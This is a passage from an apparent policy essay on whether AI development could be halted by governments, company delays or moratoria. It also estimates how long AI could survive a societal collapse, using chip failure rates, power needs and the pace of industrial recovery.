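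An American ban would also leave China free to continue. In September the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the governments promise to exchange views but set no limits on development. After Trump met Xi Jinping in China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It would in any case restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how AI is trained.

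### Delays by the laboratories

Some companies have shown restraint by slowing their own work without a government forcing them to. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027 at the earliest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller internal research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

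Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants to prevent AI systems from speeding up their own improvement so much that people can no longer control it. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but has not yet imposed one that long on Anthropic. If a company finished a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep its latest model out of this work for about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 75 per cent for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

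These delays show that a company can hold back while its competitors continue, but they are short and Anthropic decides when they end. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months, so a few more such delays could use up the American lead if Chinese developers did not slow down. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares in November, and its public shareholders may object to long delays. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded to Amodei's announcement by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

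### Proposals for a halt or a slower pace

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the British House of Lords, wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he calls on Britain to lead efforts towards an international agreement. He thinks the major military powers share an interest in a halt because they could lose control of their own armed forces' AI.

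The nuclear record offers some support for Hunt's moratorium. Training frontier models depends on large facilities and a few suppliers, and only a few countries can currently do it, so an agreement between the United States and China might be enough for a time. However, most governments that gave up nuclear weapons had decided they did not need them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also left five nuclear powers with their weapons, whereas Hunt's moratorium would have to restrain the countries furthest ahead.

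The two countries would also need to check on each other. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the United States to speed up work on technologies for verifying AI agreements between countries that do not trust each other, which suggests that existing methods are not good enough. Inspectors would have to find undeclared data centres as well as visit declared ones, because a country could hide data centres as Iraq hid its nuclear programme.

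Others want to slow development without stopping it. In 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier AI, and Amodei made a similar appeal in September. He proposed independent reviewers inside each company, common safety standards among democracies, and eventually a global agreement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already called in June for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

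Fist and colleagues, several of whom have links to the American think tank Institute for Progress, are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. If pacing becomes necessary, they propose that the government define the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. Beyond that point, the government would give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models.

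A slower pace fits the historical record better than a permanent halt, because many governments have delayed technologies they could not keep out for good. Some businesses would still oppose it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of seeking rules that would protect leading companies from newer rivals. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, says the risks are overblown. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown might leave idle, so its position resembles that of the British machine-makers who wanted to end their country's embargo.

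Wiblin thinks the stricter chip controls Amodei wants would give the United States more influence in negotiations with China. But the controls may also encourage China to develop its own chip industry, much as critics of Britain's embargo on textile machines warned. If that happened, American negotiators would have less to offer.

### Whether ordinary regulation would be enough

AI Impacts argues that regulators could stop AI without a dramatic treaty. Its main example is American nuclear power, which regulation stifled while the rest of the economy continued to grow. Nuclear research slowed elsewhere too, and countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. AI Impacts also says that most invention in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that an industry that regulators crush in one place does not usually move to another country. Preventing an invention is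 also easier than stopping others from copying it afterwards, which suggests that banning new training would be easier than recalling published weights.

However, AI development is already strong in both the United States and China. If regulators suppressed the American industry, Chinese developers, who are less than a year behind by Amodei's estimate, could continue without it. Nuclear power was also easier to give up than AI would be, because it had substitutes.

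AI Impacts doubts that fear of losing the benefits would prevent a ban, because policymakers hear similar promises about many technologies and cannot know which are true. This argument was stronger in 2023 than at the end of 2026, when officials had seen models find software vulnerabilities better than nearly all human experts and Trump was treating AI as a contest the United States must win.

### The claim that nobody can stop AI

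Barnett and colleagues argue in their essay for Mechanize that competition makes full automation inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, compares this view to the religious doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, another AI company, thinks people can still favour AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them.

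Drago argues that societies with similar needs have not always adopted the same technology. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although they could have made handcarts. He also notes that governments and investors supported solar and wind power for years before either could compete with fossil fuels. These cases count against the claim that all civilisations develop roughly the same technologies in the same order. Another of his examples, the loss of Roman concrete, is weaker because medieval builders kept much of the knowledge.

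They do less to show that a government could stop AI. Renewable energy succeeded as a substitute, and Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can control technologies that have good substitutes. Drago replies that their argument is impossible to disprove, because whenever people give up a technology, Mechanize can say that it offered no decisive advantage. This objection is fair unless someone defines "decisive" in advance.

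Drago also points out how few people can advance frontier AI. He notes that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and raised its offer when he refused. If such researchers are this scarce, their refusal to work on dangerous systems could delay those systems, and Drago suspects that Mechanize calls automation inevitable partly to recruit them. A government would find it harder to control these researchers by law. For more than a century, Britain banned its skilled artisans from emigrating, but Samuel Slater still reached America.

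### The power needed to enforce a ban

A state strong enough to keep AI banned might be dangerous in other ways. AI Impacts quotes Nora Belrose, who fears that a global government with this power would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. It also quotes Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay and who argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state. Better algorithms might eventually let someone build very advanced AI on a personal computer, and research could move to countries with weaker laws.

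The danger of intrusive enforcement depends on what the state bans. To limit large training runs, inspectors would need access to chip factories, sales records and big data centres. This would intrude on a few companies but hardly affect anyone else. To stop people from possessing model weights, police would have to search private computers. If training became possible on a handful of chips, enforcing a ban on training would require similar searches. A pause of ten or twenty years might end before then, and so need far less surveillance than a permanent ban.

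AI Impacts replies that governments have restrained several frightening technologies for about 50 years through ordinary institutions. It accepts that much less evidence shows a pause could last 1,000 years, but doubts that a police state would last longer than normal regulation. Either would need each new generation to believe in it, including the officials who enforce it.

Governments can also misuse powers that fall far short of a police state. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove reports that Amodei had also resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The published accounts do not show that the June order to cut off the company's models was a punishment, and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason for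 it, but the order came soon after the dispute over surveillance. Fist and colleagues want any new rules to avoid creating a regulator that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

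## Whether advanced AI could be lost after a collapse

Because a model's weights are easy to copy, it is hard for a government to find every copy, and a war or an economic breakdown would be unlikely to destroy them all. But the weights are useless without electricity and working chips, and chips can't be copied like files. Whether AI could disappear in a collapse depends on which of these would fail first and whether anyone could replace it.

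### What AI needs to keep working

The table applies Maas's kinds of loss to each thing that AI depends on. The times are only rough judgements.

| What AI needs | How people would lose it | How soon | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Drives fail and nobody recopies them | Decades, if there are many copies | Loss of artefacts |
| Working chips | Chips fail and nobody replaces them | Years to decades | Loss of artefacts |
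| Chip factories and their suppliers | Plants close, or one essential supplier disappears | Months | Production-base loss |
| Electricity | Power stations or grids stop | Hours to weeks | Production-base loss |
| Unpublished training know-how | Teams break up and their members retire | A few years to a working lifetime | Design loss |

Popular open-weight models are the safest item because people in many countries have downloaded them, but the drives that hold them wear out. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 drives held a model, a tenth of the surviving drives failed each year, and nobody made new copies, only one drive on average would still work after about 66 years. One careful person with a supply of new drives could prevent this loss by recopying the file every few years. Closed models are in more danger, since the few copies are on the developer's own machines and whoever inherited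 those machines might not have the passwords. A file can also survive without the software needed to run it, which would leave its owner with a long list of numbers whose meaning had been lost.

New chips would be much harder to obtain, because so few companies can make them. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares four generations of Nvidia chips released from 2018 onwards, and TSMC manufactured all four. The machines that TSMC buys from ASML need mirrors from the German company Zeiss. If one of these firms closed, engineers elsewhere would know roughly how its products worked but might need many years to make them, as happened with the F-1 engine.

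Electricity would fail first. When attacks damaged Iran's power supply in 2026, its Bitcoin mining fell by more than three-quarters. However, running a model on a small scale takes much less power than training one. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied how civilisation might recover from a collapse, mentions a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator. It produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 5.7 kilowatts. Sixteen Nvidia V100s, the oldest chips that Cao and colleagues consider, together draw up to 4.8 kilowatts and can run a medium-sized model. A village with that windmill, some batteries and the right chips could therefore run an AI model, though slowly.

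Some of the know-how for training AI models is public. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the faults that engineers from Meta and elsewhere met when training on tens of thousands of chips. Some chips produced wrong numbers without any obvious error. The engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by such chips to seven servers, and some of the searches took days. They estimate that with ordinary methods a cluster of 100,000 chips would spend only 44 per cent of its time on useful training, because it would keep stopping to recover from failures. Their own method raises this to 80 per cent. A team without such experience could still train small models, but it would waste much of its time on large ones. Companies publish only some of what they learn, and the Fogbank case suggests that they may not know which of their habits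 matter.

### How long the existing chips would last

Evidence suggests that AI chips can survive more than three years of heavy use, despite a popular claim that they can't. The head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Chips in the French supercomputer Jean Zay run intensively for five or six years and then do lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke traces the three-year claim to an anonymous investor who quoted an unnamed Google employee.

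If a fraction *f* of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, (1 − *f*)ⁿ of the original chips still work after *n* years. A widely quoted value for *f* comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a report that attributes 148 of these to the chips and 72 to their memory. Those 220 failures equal 1.3 per cent of the number of chips in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year.

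Newer figures are lower. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 chips, and faults in the chips or their memory caused 31.7 per cent of the interruptions. If each server held the usual eight chips, about 3.3 per cent of the chips failed per year. Cao and colleagues ran 128 second-hand V100s for a year and had to replace only one.

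| Source of the rate | Chips lost each year | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training | 9% | 39% | 15% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 3.3% | 71% | 51% |
| Cao and colleagues | 0.8% | 92% | 85% |

The middle rate is the best available for a large modern cluster, but it is uncertain. Salpekar and colleagues also say that 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes. If the chips caused the same share of those failures, the rate would again be about 9 per cent a year.

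Both of the higher rates probably exaggerate permanent losses, because they count interruptions, and many faulty chips work again after a restart. In the second-hand cluster, 50 of the 58 incidents needed only a reset. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that a leading chip fails about once in 50,000 hours, which would mean more than 17 failures a year for every 100 chips, but this figure also counts interruptions. The lowest rate probably understates permanent losses, because the researchers had tested their chips beforehand and discarded the weak ones. It also rests on a single dead chip.

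The calculation also leaves out ways to make the stock last longer. Owners could run chips less hard, keep some switched off as spares, and repair broken servers with parts from others. They would need those parts, since the second-hand cluster also lost five ordinary processors and two network cards in the year.

On the other hand, a constant rate ignores ageing and assumes that chips fail independently. Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia chips, shows why that may be wrong. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the machine needed three rounds of repairs in nearly seven years. From 2016 its chips began to fail because a small component on their circuit boards was corroding, according to a summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran the machine. Heat made failures more likely. Goedecke found that, in the best-cooled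 part of Titan's cabinets, over 90 per cent of the chips nearest the cold air survived six years, compared with a little over 60 per cent of those furthest from it. A world that depended on a few chip designs could lose much of its stock within a few years to an unnoticed defect.

The number of existing chips matters too. Nvidia shipped more than 3 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, according to Cao and colleagues. Even if 9 per cent of the remaining chips failed every year, about 240 would be left after a century, though real chips would probably all have worn out by then. But 16 V100s are enough to run a medium-sized model, so people could go on using AI long after they had too few chips to train a new frontier model. Many could do without data-centre chips. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has written about running a model with 27 billion weights on his laptop.

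### Three kinds of collapse

If one leading country collapsed and the others carried on, the loss would be local. If that country were the United States, American companies might lose their closed weights and would certainly lose many of their teams. But Chinese developers are less than a year behind by Amodei's estimate, people everywhere have open-weight models, and most of the advanced chip factories are in Taiwan. American researchers would also emigrate and take their tacit knowledge with them, as Samuel Slater did.

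The collapse of a smaller country could do more damage. The Netherlands and Taiwan have far fewer AI researchers than the United States, but the world has no other source for ASML's best machines and no quick replacement for TSMC's factories. Losing either could stop the supply of leading chips everywhere.

In such a breakdown, with power grids still running, people would go on using existing models while the stock of chips shrank. They would probably stop training new frontier models much sooner, because training one takes thousands of chips in one place and the chips' owners might prefer to use them to serve customers. Whether the world lost AI altogether would depend on how fast it could start making chips again. Half the stock would be gone in about 7 years at the 9 per cent annual loss rate, and in about 21 years at 3.3 per cent. Building a chip factory takes a few years in normal times,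 but a factory built after the breakdown would need suppliers that no longer existed.

Engineers could begin with older designs. TSMC made the V100 chip without ASML's most advanced machines, and Nikon of Japan also makes machines of the older type. Cao and colleagues tested V100s by running a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. The model is too big for one V100, so they wrote their own software to spread it over many. Their 128 chips processed about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while a server with eight H100s, a leading chip of 2023, processed about 20,000. The old chips also used roughly 30 times as much electricity per token. With chips like these, AI would be slow and expensive but still available. Losing the production base would therefore mean losing AI worldwide only if the older factories failed as well.

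If industrial society failed everywhere, nearly all AI would stop within weeks as the grids went down. A few people might keep a model running on solar panels or a windmill. Whether the loss was permanent would depend mainly on how long industry took to return. People who restored electricity after twenty years would find many usable chips and readable drives, but after two centuries they would probably find none.

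### Rebuilding AI from what survives

As with the bomb, people who had lost AI would at least know that it was possible. Repeating an old result is also far cheaper than achieving it the first time. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders, puts the cost at about $43,000 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's chips (quoted in Willison). In January 2026, Karpathy trained a slightly better model in 3.04 hours for about $73, a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years.

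Survivors could not do it for $73, however, because that sum was the rent for three hours on a server with eight H100s. That price depends on TSMC's factories, a data centre and a power grid already existing, and on the training text being available to download. According to Willison, in *nanochat*, the software is only about 8,000 lines long, but it relies on PyTorch, a much larger collection of free software. The work took 5,376 chip-hours in 2019 and about 24 in January 2026. The reduction came partly from better methods, which survivors could read about, and partly from faster chips, which they could not make.

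GPT-2 was also a very weak model by present standards. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations, the limit in the Sanders and Casar bills, takes nearly 300,000 times as much computation as Karpathy's run, if his chips ran at the speed assumed earlier for a leading 2023 chip. A society with a handful of working servers could recreate the AI of 2019 but not the AI of 2026.

After a long collapse, survivors would have to rely on paper. Karpathy's 8,000 lines would fit in a book of about 160 pages. A model with a trillion weights would fill about 670 million pages, at 1,500 numbers a page. Rodriguez describes a plan that Harvard's librarian drew up after the Second World War to microfilm the 500,000 most important books, a total of 250 million pages, in case civilisation collapsed. Harvard never carried it out. Preserving the method on paper is therefore much more practical than preserving the model.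 At present even the method is at risk, because researchers publish most AI papers online and few libraries keep printed copies.

### How soon industry might return

Rodriguez's best-case guess is that survivors of a very deep collapse would regain today's technology in 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, with a warning that some parts were probably substantially wrong.

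She imagines that people have gone back to hunting and gathering. She expects them to return to farming within years, because farming arose independently in several regions once the climate became stable after the last ice age. Industry is harder to predict because the industrial revolution happened only once. She assumes that it takes 10,000 years on average to get from farming to industry, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then divides these times by the amount that the remains of our civilisation would speed things up:

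| Influence on recovery | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, less the resources already used up | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving books and examples | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

The low figures multiply to about 2.7 and the high ones to 90. Dividing 10,000 years by each product gives her best-case range.

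Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, and she calls this part of her argument very speculative. Without this part, the combined factor would be between 0.5 and 9, and the best-case range would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her ranges also omit her uncertainty about the 10,000-year figure, which she thinks could be anywhere from 500 to 30,000 years. Her figures are therefore too uncertain to use as a forecast, but even the shortest is longer than drives and chips are likely to last.

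She has stronger evidence that survivors would have useful knowledge and materials. About 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books last longest. Survivors could melt down scrap metal and copy precision screws, which took centuries to perfect the first time. They would not run out of coal. One American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain did in 1850.

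Some readers think Rodriguez is too pessimistic about recovery, and others think she is too optimistic. One commenter on her draft expected survivors of most collapses to be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years, because they would have germ theory, basic physics and many abandoned generators. Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers. She also concedes that some critical skills may be impossible to learn from books.

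An essay in the magazine Aeon develops that last worry. It argues that most past collapses were slow and fairly mild. The Maya decline, for example, took three centuries, and writing, trade and city life continued in some places until after the Spanish arrived. But a Maya farmer could feed himself without the state, whereas people in industrial societies depend on electricity and do not even know how a zip works. Groups and institutions now hold the knowledge that individuals used to have. The essay gives examples of this idea but does not test it. Chip-making fits it well. No single person knows how to make an advanced chip, so survivors would need teams from several industries, and those teams could form only after farming and trade had recovered enough to support them.

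### AI models as a store of knowledge

AI might also help people recover from a collapse, because a model trained on much of the world's writing can explain how to purify water, set a bone or build a generator. The model can fit on a single drive and, unlike a book, can answer follow-up questions. This could be very valuable to a small group without a doctor or an engineer.

But a model would be a poor replacement for a library. A book needs no electricity and can last for centuries in a dry place. Models also make mistakes, and survivors could not easily check their answers. Much tacit knowledge was never in the training text, so a model could describe how glass should look when it is ready to blow but could not correct an apprentice at the furnace. Survivors would do best to use a model in the early years, while their chips still worked, to learn what they most needed and write it down.

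### Skills that people stop practising

AI could also cause skills to disappear before any collapse. If companies let AI do the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from, they may stop hiring beginners. If a profession stopped recruiting, and its members had 40-year careers and evenly spread ages, a quarter of them would have retired after ten years and all of them after forty. Nobody would notice the loss as long as the AI worked. The people who remain may also become worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. Older American weapons designers believed that their young colleagues had become worse at spotting mistakes during the testing pause of 1958 to 1961.

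Most such losses would do little harm. Few people today can make a candle, and hardly anyone suffers for it. AI may even help people keep difficult skills, because a patient, always-available tutor makes them easier to learn. In Henrich's model, easier learning would reduce the number of learners needed to sustain a skill.

The danger is losing skills that people need to restore AI itself. AI companies already use their models to help develop new ones. If power companies and chip factories came to depend on AI in the same way, their staff might be unable to restart a plant without it, and there would be no AI until the plant was running. Airlines face a milder version of this problem with autopilots, so they make pilots practise flying by hand. Chip-makers and grid operators could similarly have their staff practise running part of a plant with the AI switched off.
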